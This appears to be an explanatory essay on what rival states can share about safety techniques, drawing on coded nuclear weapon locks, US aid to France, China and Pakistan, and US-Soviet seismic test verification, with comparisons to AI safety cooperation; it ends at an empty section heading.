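# What scientists in rival states can pass to each other about safety techniques

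## The question, and how to tell whether a safety technique has passed

States that compete in dangerous technologies sometimes help each other handle them safely. Late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ran joint experiments on verifying nuclear tests. American laboratories later worked with Russian and Chinese ones on guarding nuclear material, and biologists and AI researchers have kept up similar contacts across political divides.

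States have reason to help their rivals prevent accidents. A nuclear weapon fired by mistake, a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory or an AI system that gets out of its developers' control can harm people far from the country responsible, and in a crisis the neighbours may mistake the accident for an attack. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. A state that leads in a technology may benefit from sharing part of it. Rivals may also want fewer surprises from each other, or may need to split costs that are too high for either. Yet governments often refuse such help because it might make the rival's weapons more usable or its research faster, spies can use visits as cover, and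 nobody can take knowledge back once a competitor has it.

Both impulses were visible in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the two governments discussing a notification system for AI incidents amid accusations of AI theft. Days later, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). An alert lets one side know that something has gone wrong on the other, but it doesn't change either side's means of prevention, which are harder to share.

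### Safety techniques and what can leak with them

A safety technique is a device, method or rule that makes accidents, theft or unauthorised use less likely. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) is a method of guarding, tracking and measuring nuclear material to prevent theft or detect it. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object, such as a warhead, and shows only an agreed yes-or-no answer, so an inspector can check the object without learning its design.

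Containment is the set of physical and procedural measures that keep a dangerous organism or AI system inside its test setting. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Much of the concern about AI is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

Capability leakage occurs when safety help also increases the recipient's dangerous abilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures how well an AI system assists cyberattacks, which developers can also use to train a system to assist them. The amount of leakage varies a good deal between areas of AI research.

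### How the knowledge travels

Publication reaches the most people and needs no agreement with the recipient. The donor decides what goes into the text, but not who reads it.

Meetings let participants ask each other questions. Diplomats classify these meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. A scientist at such a meeting can also offer negative guidance, which means telling a partner whether the partner's idea is promising without revealing the scientist's own design.

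In an exchange visit, people see the equipment and watch each other work. Joint projects allow the most sharing. When scientists from two countries' laboratories arrange and run the work themselves, with government permission, it is usually called lab-to-lab cooperation.

Much of what governments call cooperation doesn't involve passing on safety techniques. Bucknall and colleagues separate coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed without having to share any techniques. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

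What a channel can carry depends on how much of the technique people can write down. Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents do not capture and that people learn by working together. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins showed how much it can matter even when nobody has a military reason for secrecy. He followed a new type of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The Canadians published articles, spoke at conferences and received visitors. Even so, Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on somebody from it.

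Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a recipient found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked well. Competing scientists answered visitors' questions but kept the rest to themselves, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, which was well ahead of the others and had the least to fear from them.

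Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, studied an attempt by Western physicists to reproduce a Russian result after the Cold War. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow group then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced the high value, but seeing how carefully the Russians worked convinced the Glasgow team, and they kept trying through months of failure. In June 1999, with the Russian visitor back in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

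What they had picked up sounds trivial on paper: hang the crystal on a very short thread, make the trial runs in a poorer vacuum to save time, and go on varying the set-up for days before believing a low result. Collins sorts the knowledge that passes in such visits into five kinds:

- tricks that the host has kept back, or that a journal had no room to print
- details that the host does not think to mention and the guest does not think to ask about
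- things that a person can grasp only when somebody points at them
- habits whose importance neither side has noticed
- abilities that people have without being able to explain them, such as speaking their own language correctly

### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, based his theory of safety sharing between rivals on this kind of knowledge. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of nuclear safety and security technologies, he tries to explain why states have sometimes withheld such technologies even when sharing them seemed to be in their own interest. He argues that sharing depends on how complex the technique is and how well the two countries' scientists know each other.

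A simple technique can pass as an idea. Once a rival learns that a weapon can carry a coded lock, and roughly how the lock works, its engineers can build one themselves, and the donor has revealed little about its own weapons. A complex technique is part of the system around it. Engineers who build a lock deep into a warhead can hardly explain the lock without discussing the warhead. The recipient also needs tacit knowledge, which takes long contact between people who work on some of their countries' most secret projects. Without trust, governments will not permit that contact and the scientists will not speak frankly. This trust comes from years of earlier work together on less sensitive matters.

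Put together, complexity and ties give a two-by-two table:

| | Few ties between the scientists | Years of ties between the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technique** | Passes as an idea (early coded locks, United States to Soviet Union, 1960s) | Passes as an idea; the ties help but are not necessary |
| **Complex technique** | Tends not to pass, even when both sides would gain (United States and China, 1990s) | Can pass, through visits and joint work (United States and Russia, 1990s) |

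The top left cell is open to dispute. Bucknall and colleagues, much like Ding's theory, explain the Soviet case by saying that both sides saw the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to describe without compromising weapons secrets. RAND gives weight to a history of engagement between American and Soviet experts, and holds that the lack of such a history impeded sharing with China and Pakistan. If simplicity was enough, a government can wait until it has something worth sharing before it makes contact. But if the ties mattered even for simple locks, it has to begin contact years before it knows what the contact will be for, as RAND recommends with China.

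Complexity is also hard to measure. An analyst who knows that a transfer failed can easily call the technique complex, so the label needs some support other than the outcome. Complexity can change over time, too. Collins notes that experimenters eventually package a difficult procedure in "turnkey" form, ready for people who have never learned the craft. A safety technique that needed years of joint work in one decade may therefore be available ready-made in the next.

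Ding warns that the networks of scientists that spread safety techniques can also leak secrets. Collins's list of tacit knowledge suggests why this is so hard to prevent. A security officer can read a document before it leaves the building, but cannot check a habit that neither host nor guest has noticed. Leaks are therefore hardest to police during the long, close contact that a complex safety technique requires.

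### The Peltzman objection

Safety help could also backfire without leaking any secret if the recipient responds to safer equipment by taking more risks. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied the American government's car safety rules from the 1960s. He reasoned that drivers who expect to lose less in a crash will drive less carefully. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a line quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a version of the same study, is more cautious about the mechanism, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

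Suppose a state carries out 100 hazardous operations a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. A rival then supplies a technique that halves the risk to 1 in 2,000. If the state keeps to 100 operations a year, it can expect one accident every twenty years. If it now feels safe enough to run 200, the expected number is 200 × 1/2,000 = 0.1 a year, the same as before it had the technique.

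If a technique halves the risk of each operation, doubling the number of operations cancels the benefit. Going from 100 operations to 150 would still cut the expected number of accidents by a quarter, but going to 300 would raise it by half. If a technique removed nine tenths of the risk, operations would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest for weak techniques and for recipients who had been holding back for fear of accidents.

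Most researchers who have studied the response on the roads have found that it is real, but they disagree about its size. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests found some offsetting behaviour, but that they used aggregate figures, which are a poor guide to what individual drivers did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Peltzman said in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his critics accept the basic theory and that the debate is over magnitude. He added that he had never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

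When the recipient is a rival, the donor minds the extra operations as well as the accidents. In the case of 150 operations, accidents become rarer, but the rival also does 50 per cent more of something the donor fears. RAND argues that sharing AI "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously", for instance by putting somewhat safer but still unreliable systems into military use. American officials similarly feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

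It is unsettled whether competition makes risk compensation worse. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a theoretical model by Robert Trager and colleagues, holds that worrying risk compensation can occur without competition but that competition often exaggerates it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the maximum private risk that players faced and found that unsafe choices followed the state of the race rather than the level of risk. If governments behaved like those players, a technique that only lowered the risk would do little to make them bolder, and a donor would have more reason to worry about changing who is ahead. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, though, and the Pakistani case shows that officials have taken the objection seriously enough to withhold help.

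### Four questions for each case

The first step is to establish whether what passed was a general idea, a document, equipment or the skill to run it, since only the idea may have passed at a meeting. Participants tend to remember the contact as a whole, so it helps to name the technique and the channel.

Collins had a clear test for his lasers, which either worked or did not. It is harder to tell whether a recipient has used a safety technique, because success means that an accident did not happen. Ding has told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, but such a record could owe as much to domestic effort as to foreign help. Better evidence would be equipment in service, a changed regulation, a training course or a budget line. The best evidence is that the recipient keeps using the technique without the donor.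 Soon after the breakthrough in Glasgow, for example, a member of the Glasgow team repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

**What else passed?** This question covers capability leakage and what each side learned about the other's programme and people. Leakage is difficult to prove because the recipient might have made the same advance unaided. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets in AI sooner or later, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. Anyone alleging leakage therefore needs to estimate how much time the recipient saved.

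Why contact ended affects how much knowledge survives, because tacit knowledge fades when the people who hold it retire or change jobs. Scientists may have finished the job or run out of money, or a government may have stopped them after a spying scandal or an unrelated dispute. Official contact can also end while unofficial contact continues. Strategic competition has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation (NTI, 2026). Experts from the two countries still met for an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue in July 2026, at the centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

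## Coded locks on nuclear weapons: what the United States told four other states

Since the early 1960s American officials have repeatedly had to decide how much to tell other nuclear powers about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They publicised the idea and briefed academics who raised it with Soviet scientists. They gave France indirect help with its warheads and turned down China and Pakistan. The 1962 lock was simple enough for an engineer to describe in a paragraph, but the best later models are part of the warhead.

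### How the locks work

The United States developed the locks because it was worried about its own weapons in Europe. By 1960 it had placed bombs and missile warheads with allied forces. An inspection team at the bases saw nuclear-armed aircraft on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One of the inspectors was Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed most American warheads. By January 1961 he had written a memorandum calling for coded locks.

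In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four aims that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
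- stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt, at least in part, with the threat from a deranged individual. He wrote that nobody could fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

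The first equipment for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would be an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Crews would keep those plugs, and the ones for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes designed to self-destruct. Some officers worried that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to cause this problem, and that commanders could release the number to the unit in the field if necessary. He put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to finish in August 1964.

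The United States invented the coded lock but was slow to adopt it. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no coded lock, and the military took two more years to fit them all. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

Engineers label successive models by letter. Category A, for missiles, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, which the crew entered through a portable device plugged into the weapon. Category B let a bomber crew enter the code from the cockpit, and its later versions limited the number of wrong attempts. Category D takes six digits and recognises several codes, so commanders can unlock one group of weapons while the rest stay locked, or run an exercise with a training code that unlocks nothing. Category F takes twelve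 digits. A thief with ten guesses would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code (10 ÷ 10,000) and a one in 100 billion chance of finding a twelve-digit code.

Longer codes don't stop someone who bypasses the keypad by rewiring the weapon. Designers attached the early locks to the weapon's electrical circuits, where a competent technician could wire around them. They later put the lock deep inside the warhead and added a protective skin. After too many wrong codes or an attempted break-in, Category D and F locks disable the weapon until it has gone back to the factory. According to a New York Times investigation, *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), the disabled lock in some designs sets off a small explosion that ruins the warhead.

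Coded locks guard against misuse, while separate devices help prevent accidents. For example, some sensors keep a missile warhead unarmed until it has accelerated as it would in a real flight. Pakistan later built both kinds of device for itself.

### The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963

A magazine article presented the idea in 1961, before Kennedy gave his order. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, spoke about the locks at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Officials also briefed American academics, who raised the locks with Soviet scientists in 1963 at Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from East and West that began in 1957. The Americans had another opportunity to discuss the locks at a meeting in Chicago.

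The Americans shared only the general idea that the United States was fitting its weapons with coded switches and considered it safe to do so. Any Soviet official who read American material on arms control could come across McNaughton's speech. The academics could also answer questions and convey how seriously Washington took the matter, without committing their government to anything.

It is much harder to show that the Soviet Union fitted locks because of this, since accounts of what it had conflict. General Anatoli Gribkov, who helped to plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba in 1962, implied in a 1994 history of that operation that Soviet forces had technical controls on their weapons at some point. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer and Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in his 2004 memoir that the Soviets never had PALs of their own, relied on layers of people watching one another,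 and showed no interest when Americans approached them about the locks in 1971. The disagreement may be partly over words. A code that blocks a missile's launch does much the same job as a PAL while the warhead is on the missile, but it does not protect the warhead once somebody removes it.

Even a firm date for the first Soviet locks would not show whether the speech or the Pugwash talks led to them. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of local commanders, and a country that built intercontinental missiles could easily make a coded switch. They could also have taken the idea from the 1961 article without meeting anybody. To credit the speech or the talks, a historian would need a Soviet document or a participant's testimony that engineers began work, or began sooner, because of the American news. The contact could plausibly have supplied an argument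 for the locks. Soviet officers who feared that a lock might fail in wartime would have been raising the same objection that Wiesner had faced, and the American side had already accepted the answer to it.

The Americans gave away little in return. Their communications were already an obvious target. A careful Soviet planner might have seen the locks as another reason to target them, since a locked weapon is useless if the code never arrives from headquarters, as Wiesner himself told Kennedy.

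### France and negative guidance

France had its own bomb by 1960. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations disapproved of it, but President Nixon took the opposite view. Bruno Tertrais, a French researcher on nuclear strategy, explained in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Nixon could not stop the French programme and decided to help it. Helping would strengthen the Western deterrent, tie France more closely to its allies and teach Washington more about the French force.

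American law restricted the sharing of warhead information. The two governments got round this with negative guidance, also known as "20 questions". French specialists described an approach they were considering, and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed the practice in 1989 and dated the secret programme to 1973. The declassified papers announced in History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear* (2011) date it to 1970 or 1971.

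Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from about a million (2²⁰) if each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Real design questions do not divide so neatly, but negative guidance can still speed up the recipient's weapons programme considerably, because a designer who learns early that an approach will fail can save months of work and perhaps a nuclear test.

It also requires the recipient to disclose information first. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis 2010), a paper by the American arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, says that French experts apparently disclosed significant design information in the safety exchanges. The experts could not be certain where that information went afterwards. *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French* (Handyside 1972), a State Department cable, shows that the Americans planned to keep Britain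 generally informed of the talks without telling France.

France received help with more than safety. A memorandum of March 1971, listed in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was weighing help in three areas: advanced computers, ballistic missiles and nuclear safety. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, a collection of official records, includes Nixon's order for limited, interim help to the missile programme. *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh 1974), a Pentagon official's report from December 1974, covers both the missile help and the safety talks. The missile help included modern re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, and France is also believed to have learned about the missile defences around Moscow. This was large-scale capability leakage in the usual sense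 of the term, but Washington intended it. Tertrais writes in WMD Junction that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never supplied a warhead design that France could not have developed alone.

Whether any of it was legal is disputed. Tertrais thinks Washington may have broken the spirit of its own law and at times the letter. When Ullman's article appeared, the White House insisted that the cooperation had always complied with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. By then, a 1985 amendment to an older agreement allowed the United States and France to exchange some classified information on safety and security directly.

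Nobody has shown publicly that a particular French lock or safety device came out of these talks. In *France*, a study of the country's nuclear command and control, Pelopidas found that accounts of several key components are partial or conflicting, or that little is known about them. There is better evidence that the two governments valued the exchange, since they gave it a legal basis in 1985 and renewed the agreement in 1996.

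### China's requests

China began asking for help with PALs in the early 1980s and continued into the 1990s. It lacked the engineering, particularly a way to make a lock that a skilled person could not bypass. It did not need to be told the idea, because the existence of the locks had by then been public for two decades.

China did have a friendly contact in Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos during the 1970s. In January 1979 he dined in Washington with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that this was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew lectured in Shanghai in 1980 and agreed to come back only if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. The Chinese let him walk through its tunnels, and he was the first Western visitor to do so. He had left Los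 Alamos by then and travelled as a private citizen, years before the wider programme between the two countries' laboratories and the spying allegations of the Cox Report.

The Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s that sharing PALs with China would be too risky. Sanger and Broad report that its experts feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and give China insights into how American systems worked. The technology could improve warheads because the lock sits among the firing circuits, and a designer can put what he learns about those circuits to other uses.

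Sharing the details of American systems might reveal their weaknesses. Somebody who understands a lock in detail may learn how to defeat it, and if a warhead disables itself when disturbed, an enemy might learn to trigger that deliberately. The risk of a stolen weapon seems smaller with China, because a state with its own arsenal gains little from being able to unlock an American bomb. A group with no nuclear weapons would gain far more, so the United States also has to trust the recipient to keep the details secret.

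### Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials debated at least twice whether to help it control them. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give the weapons up. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States was preparing to invade neighbouring Afghanistan, and officials feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistani warheads. Both times, atomic scientists favoured technical sharing, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would be illegal. Under the 2001 legal analysis, even protective equipment for the weapons programme would violate American and international law. Some officials also feared, as others had with China, that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs.

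Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. This would be hard to disprove, because a good PAL resists anyone who tries to open it and examine its workings, including a foreign buyer. Pakistan could have avoided sealed American hardware by designing its own lock with negative guidance, but Lewis points out that its weapons designers would then have had to describe their warheads to Americans, as the French had done. He suspects that the fear of giving away secrets mattered too.

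What Pakistan accepted was help with everything around the warhead. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million on it in six years, drawing on earlier American work in Russia, where both governments had declassified some warhead information to make safety exchanges easier. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, puts the sum appropriated from 2001 to 2007 at more than $100 million. Published accounts leave it unclear whether the usual figure includes items that the United States supplied openly, such as helicopters. The package included:

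- fences, surveillance systems, intrusion detectors and night-vision goggles
- monitors for doorways and gates, and other equipment for tracking nuclear material
- training for about 200 Pakistanis, mostly by Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, who went home to train others
- help in setting up a personnel reliability programme, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons
- a nuclear security training centre in Pakistan, which was still not operating in 2010

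American officials could seldom see the results. The equipment went to the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the arsenal, and Pakistan would not reveal where it ended up, because that might disclose where its weapons were and how much bomb fuel it was producing. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official told Sanger and Broad. In two assessments in November 2007, American intelligence judged the arsenal safe under the conditions at the time, but could not separate the effect of the aid from that of Pakistan's own reforms, which included a new command authority and a security force of about 10,000 troops. The evidence of use is stronger for the training and the screening programme than for the equipment, because Pakistani staff continued both themselves. Lewis concluded in 2010 that the aid had succeeded "by most anecdotal measures".

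Pakistan appears to have built coded controls of its own. From the early 2000s General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, described them as the "functional equivalent" of PALs. Lewis doubts that they are equivalent. He infers from published descriptions that a pilot or missile crew receives a code shortly before use and enters it from the cockpit or the launcher. Such controls are an important safeguard, but one code often serves a whole class of weapons and can become known. A technician can also bypass a device that sits outside the warhead. If Lewis is right, Pakistan reached roughly the level of the early American locks without American hardware, but still lacked the tamper protection that had made the later ones difficult to share.

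### Ding's explanation and its rivals

Ding explains this pattern by the complexity of the lock and the ties between scientists. The cases also differed in the law that applied, the political damage to Washington, and how the recipient stored its weapons.

| | Status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Contact between weapons scientists | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1961–63** | No treaty yet | Little, mainly at conferences | Described the idea openly |
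| **France, from 1970–71** | Nuclear-weapon state | Secret talks that became regular cooperation | Commented on French ideas |
| **China, 1980s–1990s** | Nuclear-weapon state | Visits from the 1970s | Refused PALs |
| **Pakistan, after 1998** | Not a nuclear-weapon state | Little | Refused PALs, gave equipment and training |

Complexity explains these cases well, and there is evidence of how complex the locks were apart from whether they were shared. Wiesner called the first locks simple in 1962, before anybody tried to pass them to Moscow, and designers made later ones harder to separate from the warhead for reasons unrelated to foreign requests. Pakistan's home-made controls also fit this explanation, because the simple part spread without help but the tamper protection apparently did not.

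The evidence that ties between scientists matter is weaker. Scientists favoured sharing with Pakistan although they had little history with its weapons designers, and Agnew wanted to help every nuclear state, including Iran if it became one. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad. The refusals came from officials in Washington. Ding could reply that longer cooperation would have reassured those officials, and that a few visits by a retired laboratory director could not have the same effect. The four cases cannot rule that out, because none of them involved a decision about sharing a modern PAL with a rival whose scientists the United States had known well for years.

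The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explains less about whom the United States helped than the American debates suggest. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it forbids those states to help any others make or acquire nuclear weapons. France and China qualify as nuclear-weapon states, but Pakistan does not. The treaty was therefore an obstacle to helping Pakistan, though lawyers could argue over whether a lock helps anyone to make a bomb. It doesn't explain why the United States refused to help China. American law covered all of these countries, but its effect depended on what the president wanted. Nixon found a way round it to help France, and Lewis notes that "willful Administrations" had evaded such restrictions before.

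The political explanation fits the French case especially well. Washington wanted a stronger French force, so it had little reason to fear that safety talks would help French designers. Any improvement to China's warheads would have been hard to defend, even more so after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. In 1998 help for Pakistan would have undercut the demand that it disarm. But by 2007 the Bush administration had given up that demand and still withheld PALs, so reluctance to accept Pakistan as a nuclear power cannot be the whole explanation. The fear of leakage, the legal ruling and Pakistan's own suspicions remain possible reasons.

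Pakistan reportedly stored its nuclear cores apart from the warheads' explosives, and both apart from the missiles and aircraft, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2007), a report for the US Congress. A thief would have to steal and assemble several components, so a PAL inside the warhead would add little protection in peacetime. The lock might also encourage the higher readiness that American officials feared. The American military had come to accept PALs partly because they allowed it to disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

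The argument is weaker for a crisis with India. Pakistan planned to assemble its weapons quickly in such a crisis, with or without better locks, and might send some into the field under fairly junior commanders. A tamper-resistant lock would matter most then. Lewis nevertheless advised against pressing Pakistan to accept detailed PAL designs. He argued that if Pakistan's leaders came to believe Americans had learned where the weapons were, they might bring them out earlier in a crisis or secretly keep a few assembled at all times.

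Publication would avoid some of these difficulties. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) describes a colleague's 1999 proposal, made after a military coup in Pakistan, to declassify basic information about the locks. Pakistani engineers could then have built the locks themselves, without using American hardware they might distrust or admitting American visitors. But basic information would mostly have covered the simple part of the technique, which Pakistan seems to have managed anyway. A full account of the tamper protection would have been more useful to Pakistan, but it would also have helped anyone trying to break into an American weapon.

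## Measuring each other's nuclear tests and warheads, 1986 to 2002

Methods of measuring nuclear explosions are the nuclear counterpart of AI evaluations, because they are useful in arms control only if both sides trust the results. A coded lock, by contrast, protects a weapon whether or not a rival trusts it. In the late 1980s American and Soviet scientists tested measurement methods at each other's test sites and on a Soviet warship. In the 1990s they worked on information barriers for checking warheads.

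This work arose from a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Both governments promised to respect the limit anyway. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

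### A private agreement

The American and Soviet governments each insisted that a test ban would be impossible to verify. Tom Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, wanted to "call the bluff of both parties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. In May 1986 he proposed that American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and that Soviet seismologists do the same in Nevada. The Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed within a week. Its vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had stopped Soviet testing in 1985 and was trying to persuade the United States to follow.

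The first station was running by 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the team used portable instruments to find quiet sites on granite, then drilled boreholes up to 100 metres deep for permanent instruments. Three stations formed a triangle around the test site, each 200 to 300 kilometres away. Soviet staff lived at the stations, American staff visited from a nearby town, and American foundations paid most of the American costs.

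Soviet scientists got less access in return. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in a Russian history of the project, report that in November 1986 the State Department refused to let a Soviet delegation into Nevada, so the visitors had to choose their sites using material from American colleagues. They had also seen the American equipment in Dallas and reported home that it performed about as well as the best Soviet models but was much closer to being ready for use. Their institute hurried to finish its own digital recording system and installed it beside the American one at Deep Springs, California. The project therefore improved Soviet seismology as well as American knowledge of Kazakhstan. The Soviet gain was mainly in the ability to monitor tests, which was the purpose of the exchange.

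In 1987 the Soviets set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near Semipalatinsk while three American congressmen and several reporters watched. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 10-ton blast, which had one fifteen-thousandth of the energy the treaty allowed. Two minutes before one of the explosions, the recorder began to move, and many onlookers thought the Soviets had fired early. A seismologist from San Diego recognized almost at once that the signal came from a distant earthquake.

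The stations also measured how well the rock carried seismic waves. Seismologists had inferred from distant recordings that the rock under Semipalatinsk absorbed much less energy than the rock under Nevada, and measurements close to the site confirmed it. At the same distance, an explosion in Kazakhstan produced waves more than twice as large as an equal one in Nevada.

Seismologists who had taken part in the experiment told Amramina and Pilipenko that most of the results had not surprised them. The experiment mattered more to politicians, who could no longer so easily pick whichever expert suited them. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that experts still disagreed about whether results from a few stations near one test site would hold across the Soviet Union. A 10-ton blast also could not show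 exactly how large a wave a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion would make.

### How a legal test could look like a violation

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude, a measure of the size of its seismic waves after correction for distance. The usual formula is:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant b describes how fast magnitude rises with yield. The constant a depends largely on the local rock and is higher where the rock carries waves well. Scientists estimate both from explosions of known yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that the United States had published enough of its yields to establish the relationship for Nevada. For Semipalatinsk, scientists had plenty of recordings but hardly any confirmed yields. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) could use recordings of 96 presumed nuclear explosions in one part of the site, but recordings alone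 cannot determine a.

Commonly used constants are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. Suppose the Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons:

- **True magnitude at Semipalatinsk:** 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08
- **Yield if an analyst uses the Nevada constants:** log₁₀(yield) = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, which gives about 465 kilotons

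The legal test looks three times its actual size. The same explosion in Nevada would have had a magnitude of 5.68, so the analyst needs to subtract 0.40 before using the Nevada formula. Subtracting only 0.20 would still give an estimate of about 260 kilotons. The size of this correction was central to the American argument over Soviet compliance, and a seismologist who thought the rocks at the two sites were fairly similar could accuse the Soviet Union of noncompliance in good faith.

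Random error would remain even with the right constants. The State Department put the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet yields at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and double the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300. If a country conducts many tests at the limit, about half of them will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose best estimates could come out above 150 kilotons. The same methods gave about as many American ones. It concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. To improve the estimates, it mainly recommended calibrating the test sites with explosions whose yield both sides had measured independently.

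### The Joint Verification Experiment

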